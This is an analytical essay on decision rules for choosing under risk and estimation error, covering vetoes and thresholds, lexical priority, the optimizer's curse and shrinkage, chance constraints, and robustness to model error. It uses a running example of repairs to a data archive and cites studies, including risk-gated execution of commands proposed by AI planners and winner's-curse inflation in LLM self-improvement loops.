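In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) considers an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy faster journeys, but some pedestrians might misjudge the cars' speed and die. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a death. Lee-Stronach thinks that decision theory can accommodate this belief, though not with a fixed threshold.

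A fixed threshold is flawed because it ignores the alternatives. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that a rule cannot meet four modest conditions if it forbids acts without comparing them to others. The rule must give a verdict on every act, allow some risks and forbid some acts that are not certain to do wrong. When someone must do one of two acts that are otherwise equally good, it must also permit only the less wrongful one. Any rule of this kind must forbid some level of risk, and both available acts might exceed that level. For example, someone might be forced to play Russian roulette on a victim with either five bullets or six. Five is clearly better, but a threshold forbids both without ranking them.

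The archive's owners face a milder form of this difficulty when waiting is dangerous. If waiting has a 0.02 chance of losing the archive and nobody has proposed D, a veto threshold of 0.01 rules out C, which has a 0.012 chance of losing it, and leaves the archive with the higher risk of waiting.

Lee-Stronach shows that two other rules meet all the conditions. One is the lexical ordering, which ranks options first by the probability of the grave harm and only then by benefit. It works well for the dangerous default, and an official following it would choose C here but could never accept any extra risk to pedestrians.

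The other rule puts a ceiling on benefits. When benefits compete with a grave wrong, each further benefit counts for less, and their total always counts for less than the wrong. Combined with expected value, this ceiling produces a veto. If benefits can never count for more than M and the loss counts for L, no benefit can outweigh the expected loss pL once p reaches M / L. To get a veto at 0.01 with the archive valued at 1,000, the owners would have to believe that no benefit could be worth more than 10, but they value C's benefit at 60 in their table.

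Lee-Stronach argues that a benefit can count for less when other people also receive benefits, because the value of doing good can depend on not having done wrong to achieve it. This is persuasive when someone proposes to torture a child for the happiness of a city, but much less so for a risky repair that the owners have asked for.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) combines a lexical ordering with permission to ignore very small risks, an idea he credits to Lee-Stronach. Smith starts from the view that no number of mild headaches outweighs a death. On its own, a lexical ordering that puts avoiding deaths above avoiding headaches would forbid driving to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, since the drive might kill someone. The drive becomes permissible if the driver may ignore risks below some tiny threshold.

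If the arbiter ignores risks below 0.01, this rule chooses D, as the veto does. When no proposal's risk is below that level, the arbiter chooses the proposal with the lowest probability of loss. The rule therefore fixes the veto's worst fault, which is that it can leave nothing to choose, without changing the choice in ordinary cases.

A threshold for ignoring small risks also lets a person ignore a larger risk by dividing it into separate outcomes, as the missile commander Doris could. Suppose a person takes one pill at random from ten million painkillers, ten of which are poisoned, and may ignore any risk below one in five million. The chance of taking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore, but someone who lists each poisoned pill separately can ignore them all. If they list the harmless pills separately too, every outcome falls below the threshold, leaving none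 from which to calculate an expected value. Lee-Stronach proposed comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely one, so that at least one outcome always remains. Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the answer.

Smith uses abnormality instead of probability to decide which outcomes a person may ignore. On this *normic* account of risk, an outcome is low-risk if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need one, such as brake failure or someone running into the road. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile needs no such explanation, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. A person can no longer justify ignoring a risk just by dividing it into less probable outcomes, because "this pill or that one" needs only as much explanation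 as whichever is easier to explain. Smith proves that the verdicts eventually settle as the outcomes are divided more finely.

This solves the problem of division, but the results may surprise the archive's owners. Failing disks that die under strain need no special explanation, so the arbiter could not ignore even D's risk of 0.002 and would have to wait if waiting were safe. Conversely, a quite probable outcome can count as abnormal, and a person would then be entitled to ignore it. Smith calls this troubling and leaves it for later work. *Three conceptions of risk* observes that nobody had yet defended the normic account as the only account of risk. A normic threshold is also harder to enforce than a numerical one, because an inspector can compare 0.012 with 0.010, but two inspectors may well disagree about whether a failure would need explaining.

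### At the line and on either side of it

Another engineer offers repair G, with a benefit of 10,000 and a risk of 0.0101. With a veto at 0.01, the arbiter still carries out D. The owners give up 9,970 units of benefit to reduce the risk by 0.0081, as if the archive were worth about 1.2 million units. If a second inspection of the same disks lowered the estimate of G's risk to 0.0100, the arbiter would approve G.

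Every fixed rule has cases like this, including speed limits and voting ages. Defenders of a fixed rule can say that an arbiter who makes an exception for G will have to consider every later request for one, and will sometimes judge badly. That is a good reason to accept small losses near the threshold, but a weaker one when the loss from a single refusal exceeds all the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

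Like a chance constraint, a veto does not depend on how much harm would follow. Huemer illustrates this with a soldier who can end a just war in three ways, under a rule that forbids exposing any one innocent person to more than a 10% chance of being killed.

| Tactic | Chance of death for any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
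| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Only the first tactic breaks the rule. If the soldier could not bomb the building, the rule would require destroying a city to avoid a slightly larger risk to one man. A threshold on the chance of killing anyone would exclude the city, where deaths are certain, but it would still favour the building over the brother.

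The natural fix is to set a stricter threshold for greater harm. The owners might accept a 0.01 risk of losing one archive and a 0.001 risk of losing ten. The expected loss is then at most 0.01 archives in both cases, so the veto becomes a limit on expected harm. The owners now have to compare harms with one another, but they still don't have to compare harms with benefits, which is usually harder.

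A veto also makes no distinction between risks below the threshold. Suppose repair H has a benefit of 31 and a risk of 0.0099. An arbiter who ranks the proposals that pass by benefit prefers H to D, and so accepts almost five times the risk for one extra unit of benefit. Ranking them by expected value avoids this, since D scores 28 and H about 21. But that requires putting a value on the archive, and owners who could do so would have less need of a veto. A rough value may be enough, because D has the higher expected value whenever the archive is worth more than about 127 units.

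### Screening first and optimising afterwards

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a design for wireless networks that applies a veto before an optimiser. When traffic is low, an AI planner might propose putting a mobile-phone cell to sleep to save energy. The safety of this action depends on facts missing from the proposal, such as the spare capacity of the neighbouring cells. A separate program, the executor, decides whether to release the command.

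The executor starts with checks that no benefit can override. It marks each service requirement as passed, failed or unknown. It rejects the command if any requirement fails, and if any is unknown, it withholds release until it has fetched more evidence. It can release a command without more evidence only if a cautious estimate of the risk also falls within a budget that the designers fixed beforehand. Each class of action has its own budget, so the designers can set a stricter limit where more is at stake.

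Optimisation begins only among the options that survive the veto. Fetching evidence takes time and bandwidth, so the executor chooses how to spend a limited allowance on the waiting commands, aiming to release as many as possible validly and on time. It does not rank rival plans for the network. Each command still needs the evidence that the rules require, even when the allowance runs short.

Just before releasing a command, the executor checks whether another planner has changed the relevant part of the network. If one has, the approval lapses. In a radio emulation, having a script immediately resend commands whose approval had lapsed raised on-time delivery from 77.3% to 89.9%, though it sent some extra commands. A strict veto may therefore be less disruptive than one would expect from the number of refusals, if refused proposals can quickly return for a fresh check.

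The executor always has a permitted option because it can reject a proposal or refer it to a human. But this guarantee assumes that refusal is always admissible. Refusing to put a cell to sleep wastes some electricity, while refusing a command that protects a service during a traffic surge leaves the service exposed, and a human may not answer before the deadline.

Designers can also set a veto that doesn't depend on a probability estimate. In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, the planner has no tool for changing a patient's medication on its own, so it cannot make such a change however low the estimated risk. The system made no forbidden tool calls in 18 test scenarios. The team derived those scenarios from the design's own requirements, so the result is evidence that the software follows its rules but provides little evidence about whether patients would be better off.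 Errors in risk estimates don't affect this kind of veto, but a professional has to handle every medication change, including the harmless ones.

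## How choosing among estimates magnifies their errors

The winning proposal is likely to fall short of its estimate, and the shortfall can be large. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten options the average shortfall is about 1.54, and with thirty it is about 2.

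Each of these estimates is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces a bias, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is favourable. This also happens when the options differ in value. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the best option's estimate, which on average equals that option's true value. The chosen option cannot be worth more than the best one, so its estimate is too high on average unless the errors never affect the choice.

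The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give these figures for three options with evenly spaced values. The gap and the overestimate are both measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Probability of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
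| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper reported an overestimate of 0.22 for a gap of one and 0.05 for a gap of two, but a mistake in the simulation made these figures much too low.

Suppose that repairs B and C are truly worth 50 and 48, and that engineers estimate each risk with an independent error of about 0.005, which is 5 units of expected value. An arbiter comparing only these two repairs picks the better one about 61% of the time. Wrong picks lose an average of 0.8 units per decision, while the estimate of the chosen repair is too high by about 2.7 on average, so the errors affect the forecast more than the choice. Gelman (2026) likewise notes in *The optimizer's curse* that the decisions need not be bad, but anyone who adds up the estimates of the chosen options will expect too much. The choices get worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

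### Correcting the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the arbiter knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule, and to rank the proposals by the result. Suppose the true values of similar proposals follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and an estimate V contains an independent, normally distributed error with variance e². The corrected value is

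m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (V − m).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it moves every estimate toward m. Less reliable estimates move further. In the example of three options worth zero, the true values don't vary, so s² is zero and every estimate shrinks to zero.

If an engineer estimated the same repair many times, the raw estimates would average out to its true value. The corrected value is the average true value of all the repairs that would receive the same estimate. This second property is more useful because the arbiter sees only estimates. It means that the highest corrected value is not too high on average, whichever repair it belongs to.

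Shrinkage can change which repair ranks first. Suppose past repairs had true values averaging 30, with a standard deviation of 20. Nobody has tried B before, so its estimate of 50 has an error of about 20, while C is routine and its estimate of 48 has an error of about 5. B's estimate keeps 400/800 of its distance from the average, which gives a corrected value of 40. C's keeps 400/425, which gives about 47, so the arbiter should choose C. If both estimates had the same error, they would keep the same fraction and B would stay ahead.

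To use the formula, the arbiter has to know how much true values vary and how large the errors are, and the errors must average zero. If every engineer understates risk by half and the arbiter takes m from the engineers' past estimates, the correction doesn't remove the bias. Taking m from the results of past repairs would remove some of it. The new proposal must also resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for untried repairs, whose estimates need the most shrinking.

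One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay recommending the remedy, objected that it isn't obvious what mean and spread to assume. Another reader gave an example that suggests a partial answer. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. One box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each of these labels includes an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. All nine actually hold 45 coins, including the box labelled 60, which looks best.

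Someone who didn't know this could still work out most of it from the labels. The nine noisy labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so nearly all their variation is noise. That leaves about 5 for the variance of the true contents. If m is the labels' average, 48.6, the 60 shrinks to about 49, just below the certain 50. But nine labels give only a rough estimate of the variance, and other rolls could have left the noisy box ahead.

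### Thresholds have a curse of their own

Marks (2013) finds in *The Satisficer's Curse* that the estimates of accepted proposals are systematically too high even when an arbiter accepts the first one whose estimate exceeds a threshold, instead of looking for the best. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of the effect for a single proposal that is worse than the default by one standard deviation of the estimation error. Its estimate will be better than the default about 16% of the time, and will then be too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average.

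If most proposals are worse than waiting, a positive estimate is therefore not enough. With waiting worth zero, the corrected value is positive only when

V > −m × e² / s².

Suppose the average proposal is worth −10, true values have a standard deviation of 10, and estimation errors have a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is then 10 × 400/100, or 40. B and C would pass with estimates of 50 and 48, but D would fail with 28. In *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, Rasmusen (1992) applies this reasoning to companies. If the status quo is better than a random innovation, managers should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better, and the more successful the company, the higher the threshold should be.

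A veto based on estimated risk is also more likely to let through a proposal that is too risky when many are submitted. Suppose a repair passes only if the engineers have 100 records of it without a loss. A repair with B's true risk of 0.03 will have a clean record about 5% of the time. If the engineers submit twenty such repairs, and their records are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

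Choosing by benefit then makes things worse, because the riskier repairs in the archive table have higher listed benefits. An unsafe repair that wrongly passes screening with a benefit of 80 will beat a safe one with a benefit of 30. Ranking by expected value would not help if the arbiter used the recorded risk, which is zero for both.

To bring the 64% down to 5%, the arbiter would have to let each unsafe repair through only 0.26% of the time, which takes about 196 clean records instead of 100. The stricter test would also reject more safe repairs. D, with a true risk of 0.002, would pass 68% of the time instead of 82%. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all twenty records came from the same faulty monitoring system, the chance of at least one unsafe repair getting through might be lower, but when one did, the others probably would too.

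An ordinary statistical test does not solve this. Hu and Tang point out that a test with a 5% error rate is valid for one candidate chosen in advance and checked on fresh data. Picking the best of several candidates before running the test removes that guarantee, as does reusing the same data in the next round.

### Picking the best of many with an imperfect scorer

Language models have made this problem easy to study because researchers can generate hundreds of candidates and then check the winners. In Hu and Tang's main experiments, a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. It produced four new versions in each round, and the best replaced the current one if it scored higher on a small set of questions. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection.

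After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting. In runs whose design the researchers had fixed in advance, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the selection questions than on the separate questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. They found the same inflation in GEPA, an existing tool for improving instructions. With 16 questions, GEPA's scores on mathematics problems rose by 6.2 points although the program had become 0.9 points worse.

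Corrections that worked for a single decision did not improve complete runs. A rule based on shrinkage ended 2.1 points below keeping the highest scorer, and a rule that chose on half the questions and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear, so the results suggest only that the rules didn't help. One possible reason is that luck had already inflated the current version's score. A new version has to beat that inflated score, so it already acts as a threshold.

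Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as a typical gain, so 64 questions are enough to detect an inflated report but too few to tell reliably whether there was any improvement.

In these experiments, selection mainly inflated the reports, but it can also make the chosen candidate worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each question and a second model, trained to judge answers, pick one. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

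Ordinary noise can't explain a fall like this. If every score's error came from the same normal distribution, the winner's true quality would keep rising with the number of candidates, though more slowly than its score. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to unusual answers, which the scorer has not learned to judge. A larger pool contains more of them, and some receive very high scores they don't deserve.

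Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. They trained a small network to predict the scorer's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error indicates how much to distrust the score. With the penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 answers. On the harder problems it was 11.0% at 512, well above 1.7% but far below the 22.1% they got by ignoring the scorer and choosing the most familiar answer. When a scorer is bad enough, penalising its doubtful scores may be worse than not using it.

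Checking the winner on separate data can also fail to expose a false gain. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model of the wrong form passes this and the other usual checks, although none of the gain it predicts is real.

### Kim and Jang's test of limits under error

If errors help proposals pass a limit, an arbiter needs to know how much error the limit can withstand. Kim and Jang measured this in four settings where they could calculate the true result of every candidate strategy. They changed the outcomes and costs by random percentages with a standard deviation of 15%, then used each rule to choose from the distorted figures.

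The first setting simulates patients with sepsis, with 21 strategies ranging from sparing to aggressive treatment. The second simulates tumours, with 23 strategies that begin treatment at different tumour sizes. For the third, Kim and Jang added simulated outcomes to the records of 3,000 real intensive-care patients, with 25 strategies. The fourth uses NASA data on aircraft engines that ran until they failed, with 25 thresholds for an overhaul. Every strategy has a budget for the total treatment or labour it uses.

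Under the mean-cost rule, the arbiter picks the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average cost is within the budget. The chance constraint allows only strategies whose estimated probability of exceeding the budget is at most 20%. An overrun in the table means the chosen strategy's true average cost was above the budget. Regret is how much worse the chosen strategy's outcome was than that of the best strategy whose true average cost was within the budget, measured in percentage points of survival or its equivalent.

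| Setting | Mean-cost rule: overruns | Mean-cost rule: regret | Chance constraint: overruns | Chance constraint: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 8.0% | 2.5 | 0.00% | 16.9 |
| Tumours | 15.2% | 0.5 | 0.02% | 11.1 |
| Intensive care | 7.3% | 3.5 | 0.00% | 14.9 |
| Engines | 5.3% | 0.4 | 0.21% | 9.5 |

The chance constraint nearly eliminated overruns but had high regret, most of which did not come from errors. In the sepsis simulator, its regret was already 14.3 points with no added error, because it excludes strategies that stay within budget on average but often exceed it. With a budget of 12 treatments, the strategy chosen under the mean-cost rule exceeded the budget for 43% of patients, compared with 13% under the chance constraint. Regret does not count the benefit of avoiding these individual overruns, so the table understates the chance constraint's value to anyone who cares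 about them.

Under the mean-cost rule, overruns rose from 4.6% of cases with seven sepsis strategies to 8.0% with 21, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. The chance constraint led to no overruns with either list. The longer list was still worth having because it contained better strategies, and survival under the chance constraint rose from 31.8% with the shorter list to 37.9% with the longer one.

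The chance constraint gave up much less value in a fifth setting, the trial of a phone app for reducing drinking, where the outcomes were real. With a budget of 15 notifications, the mean-cost rule's choice had an estimated value of 2.66 uses of the app per person, and the chance constraint's had 2.63. The estimated probability of exceeding the budget was 0.149 under the mean-cost rule and 0.115 under the chance constraint, and it varied far more under the mean-cost rule when Kim and Jang resampled the participants. Nobody knows the true best policy in this trial, so we can't tell from it how often either rule went wrong.

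Random errors are easier to handle than a consistent bias. Kim and Jang also set every cost in the sepsis simulator too low. Under the chance constraint, there were no overruns when costs were 10% too low, but there were overruns in 0.70% of cases at 30%, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%. At 30%, the mean-cost rule led to about 87 times as many overruns as the chance constraint. Small biases cause few overruns under the chance constraint because a strategy that rarely exceeds the budget usually has an average cost well below it. Once the bias is larger than that gap, overruns increase quickly. The gap also varies, and in the intensive-care setting a 30% bias led to overruns in 6.6% of cases.

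### A small average error that hid large ones

Kim and Jang then replaced the artificial errors with those of real prediction methods, including ridge regression, which fits a linear formula and keeps its coefficients small. With ridge regression in the intensive-care setting, the chance constraint led to overruns in 11.7% to 15.0% of cases and the mean-cost rule in 93% to 97%, even though the method underestimated costs by only 5.3% on average. The earlier results suggest that an underestimate this small should be harmless.

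The errors behind the average ranged from 28% too low, for four neighbouring strategies, to 79% too high for another. They partly cancel in an average, but not when someone has to choose a strategy. Overestimating a strategy's cost only removes it from the list. Underestimating it can put an unaffordable strategy on the list, where it may rank first if its outcome is good. More data reduced overruns only from 15.0% with 1,000 patient histories to 11.7% with 20,000.

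By contrast, another method underestimated costs in the tumour setting by about 14% on average, yet the chance constraint still led to no overruns there. The average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a limit will hold. An arbiter who wants to know that should look for the largest error on any single proposal, especially an error that makes the proposal look safer than it is.

Kim and Jang also tried a CVaR limit and a safety margin. When they matched the rules on the true probability of exceeding the budget, the outcomes of all three differed by at most 0.8 points in the two disease simulators and the intensive-care setting. For the engines, the CVaR limit and the margin did about five points better, but all of that difference came from one choice between two strategies at one budget.

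The rules differ more in how easily an owner can set them. With the tolerance at 20%, the true probability of exceeding the budget was between 6% and 12% under the chance constraint and between 1% and 3% under the CVaR limit. Someone who asks for 20% and gets 1% is probably giving up more than they meant to. When costs were underestimated by 30%, the safety margin still prevented all overruns, though regret was higher. Leaving room below the budget seems to matter more for preventing overruns than the formula used to set the amount.

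These experiments concern budgets, and Kim and Jang describe an overrun as a resource event rather than a catastrophe. A manager who uses too many crew-hours can usually find more, but the archive's owner cannot recover from a loss that way. A 20% tolerance is far looser than anyone would accept for the archive. With the 200 cost samples per strategy used in most of the experiments, Kim and Jang could guarantee the probability of an overrun only to within 0.13, thirteen times a limit of 0.01. The experiments are good evidence that selection magnifies errors in cost estimates, but weak evidence about how well any of these rules would control a rare disaster.

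### Why more data cannot satisfy everyone

Sun (2021) proves in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* that, even with a lot of data, no method can guarantee that an arbiter will get the full benefit and stay within the limit. The paper considers a government deciding who qualifies for a welfare programme, with a fixed budget and only sample estimates of benefits and costs. Once the sample is large enough, a good method should almost certainly stay within the budget and do at least as well as the best affordable policy. Under fairly weak conditions, no method does both *uniformly*, meaning that no single sample size is large enough for every situation the government might be in.

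The proof compares two nearly identical situations. In one, the best affordable policy costs exactly the budget and every other affordable policy is clearly worse. In the other, the same policy costs slightly more than the budget, too small a difference to detect from the sample. A method that reliably picks this policy when it is affordable will therefore also pick it often when it isn't, while a method cautious enough to avoid it will give up a clear benefit when it is affordable. A larger sample would make it possible to distinguish these two situations, but there would always be another pair too close to distinguish.

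Suppose the limit on the archive's risk is 0.012, which C meets exactly. An arbiter who rejects C to be safe has to take D, which provides 30 fewer units of benefit. If the arbiter accepts C and its true risk is 0.0121, the limit is broken, but the extra expected loss is only 0.1 units. The impossibility therefore matters much more to someone who must never break the limit than to someone who cares about how far it is broken.

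The obvious method is to apply the budget to the estimated costs and ignore their errors. Sun shows that in some situations this method reliably neither stays within the budget nor finds the best policy, however large the sample, because sampling error can make an unaffordable policy look affordable or the best policy look too expensive. Sun offers two replacements, each of which secures one of these aims. The first tightens the budget to allow for error in the estimates. The second permits overruns but penalises them. In *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), the quantity to maximise is the estimated benefit minus a penalty for each unit by which the estimated cost exceeds the budget, which also bounds the overrun.

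Sun applied both methods to data from a 2008 experiment with public health insurance in Oregon, with the budget set at the cost of the existing rules. The method that tightens the budget made fewer people eligible than the existing rules did, because costs varied so much between households that it was hard to be sure of staying within the budget. The method that charges for overruns extended eligibility to many more households, especially those with children. Sun advises choosing between them according to how strictly the budget has to hold, but charging for overruns again requires a price.

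### What the errors do to each rule

If all the estimates are about equally reliable, an arbiter who maximises expected value still makes a reasonable choice, but should expect the chosen proposal to deliver less than its estimate. When a list mixes familiar proposals with untried ones, the estimates for the untried ones have larger errors, so untried proposals are overrepresented among the highest estimates. An arbiter who doesn't shrink the estimates will then tend to choose the proposals that the engineers understand least. Ranking by benefit alone has the same weakness.

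Risk-adjusted scores offer less protection than they seem to. A variance penalty or an entropic score uses the stated risk without any deduction for the possibility that it is a guess. Yu and colleagues' penalty accounts for that kind of doubt, and an arbiter could subtract such a penalty as well as one for spread. Scores based on the worst cases also enlarge the error. If three repairs had equal true scores and each stated risk had an error of 0.005, the winner's expected value would be about 4 units too high on average, while its CVaR at 5% would be about 85 units too high. True differences between repairs grow by a similar factor when they come from risk, so the ranking may be no worse, but the winner's CVaR is a poor forecast.

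Constrained optimisation can withstand errors if the owners leave room below the limit. The room they need depends on the largest plausible error for any one proposal. They also have to decide beforehand whether they would rather miss some benefit or sometimes exceed the limit, since Sun's result means that better estimates won't always remove the need to choose.

A veto is the rule most sensitive to the length of the list. In Smith and Winkler's example, going from three options to thirty raises the winner's overestimate from 0.85 to about 2 standard deviations. If each unsafe repair has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes rises from 14% with three unsafe repairs to 79% with thirty. An inspector who looks at each repair separately has no reason to notice this. The owners could make the test stricter as the list grows, or retest the winner before carrying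 it out. Retesting on 100 new records would catch about 95% of the unsafe repairs that had passed the first time, as long as the new records did not share the faults of the old ones.

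## Judging harm when the model itself may be wrong

Retesting a repair on new records exposes only errors that show up in records. If the engineers' model of the disks leaves out the way a repair would destroy the archive, they may not find out until they lose the archive. A stated risk of 0.002 depends on the model being right, so the arbiter also needs to know how likely the model is to be wrong.

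### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the calculation. If X is the harm and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". A risk report normally states only P(X | A).

Suppose a model estimates the risk of harm at one in a million, but has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1. The case where the model is right adds just under 0.000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 0.0001. The total is therefore about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the model's estimate. Refining the calculation inside the model would barely help, since lowering its estimate to one in a billion would reduce the total only from 0.000101 to 0.000100. No proposal assessed with this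 model alone could meet a limit of one in 100,000.

The correction matters only for very low estimates. For repair A, the same doubts would raise the risk from 0.08 to 0.08002. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about a model could just as well lower the risk as raise it, but they argue that when the stated figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

To judge how often arguments fail, "Probing the Improbable" cites an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that leading journals give. Serious flaws must be more common, because many never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of the time did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle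 Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the physics, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. If theory, model and calculations each have a 0.999 chance of being adequate, the argument fails about three times in 1,000.

Their main test case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it could turn the Earth into "strange matter". One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, over a million times the stated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw.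 Earlier work had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so correcting a flaw in a safety argument does not always raise the estimated risk.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified either a figure that low or a higher one.

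Critics worry that Ord and colleagues' reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no argument proves with certainty that it is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism for harm, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They don't cancel for the archive, because a repair could destroy it in a known way, by putting strain on the disks that waiting would avoid.

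A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If two arguments each have a 0.001 chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. The later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider works this way. It argues first that any black holes would evaporate, then that stable ones couldn't shed their charge, and finally that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two engineers who work from the same faulty disk records don't reduce the risk in this way, because their errors aren't independent.

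*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference in Oxford, one of the physicists behind that analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure assumes the argument contains no mistakes. It can't be the probability of disaster unless the chance of a mistake is also that small. An arbiter still has to use some figure, however rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that there is no alternative to contested expert judgements when doing nothing is one of the options.

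For the archive, suppose there is a 0.05 chance that the engineers misunderstand the disks, in which case any repair has a 0.2 chance of destroying the data. This adds about 0.01 to the risk of each repair, raising D's to 0.012, C's to 0.021 and B's to 0.039. The order by expected value stays the same, with B at 41.5 and C at 38.6, but a veto at 0.01 now rejects every repair.

The ranking of repairs can change if we are less sure that we understand some of them than others. If the chance of misunderstanding is 0.1 for B, which nobody has tried, and 0.01 for C, which is routine, B's expected value falls to 33 and C's only to 46.

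### Choosing for the worst model

Often nobody can say how likely a model is to be wrong. *Robust* choice avoids the question. The arbiter lists the models it takes seriously, finds each proposal's lowest expected value under any of them, and picks the proposal for which this lowest value is highest. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

min over m of E_m[value of a],

where m ranges over the models and E_m is the average under model m.

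Suppose the engineers have two models. In one, the disks fail independently and the stated risks are right. In the other, the disks share a faulty power supply, and the risks are 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.005 for D.

| Proposal | Expected value, independent disks | Expected value, shared supply | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −100 | −100 |
| B | 50 | −20 | −20 |
| C | 48 | 20 | 20 |
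| D | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| E (wait) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust choice is D, which is worth at least 25 whichever model is right. If the disks are independent, the arbiter has given up 22 units by not choosing B. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely each model is, which the method doesn't consider. If the shared supply has a 0.1 chance of being real, C averages 45.2 and D averages 27.7. D has the best average only when that chance is above 0.8, so the robust arbiter acts as if the shared supply were very likely to be real.

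The answer also depends heavily on which models are on the list. If someone adds a third model in which every repair has a 0.5 chance of destroying the archive, the arbiter waits, even if nobody thinks that model is likely.

*Distributionally robust* choice replaces the list with every probability distribution within a set distance of the estimated one. A common measure of distance is *relative entropy*. For a stated risk p and a possible true risk q, it is

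q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The table shows the worst case for each repair when the distance can be at most 0.01.

| Repair | Stated risk | Highest risk allowed | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.121 | −21 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.057 | 23 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.030 | 30 |
| D | 0.002 | 0.011 | 19 |

Within the same distance, D's risk can be more than five times its stated value, but A's only one and a half times. This suits rare harms, because an error in a small risk takes many records to detect. If D's true risk were 0.011, the owners would need records of about 300 repairs, on average, before the evidence favoured that figure over 0.002 by 20 to 1. They can therefore set the distance to cover the errors that their records are too few to rule out.

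To be robust in this example, the arbiter chooses C and gives up only two units if the stated risks are right. The loss rises quickly as the distance grows. At 0.05 the arbiter chooses D and gives up 22 units, and by 0.054 it waits and gives up all 50. CVaR at 5% is also a rule of this kind, with a set of distributions so wide that it ranked waiting first.

### The most cautious plausible theory

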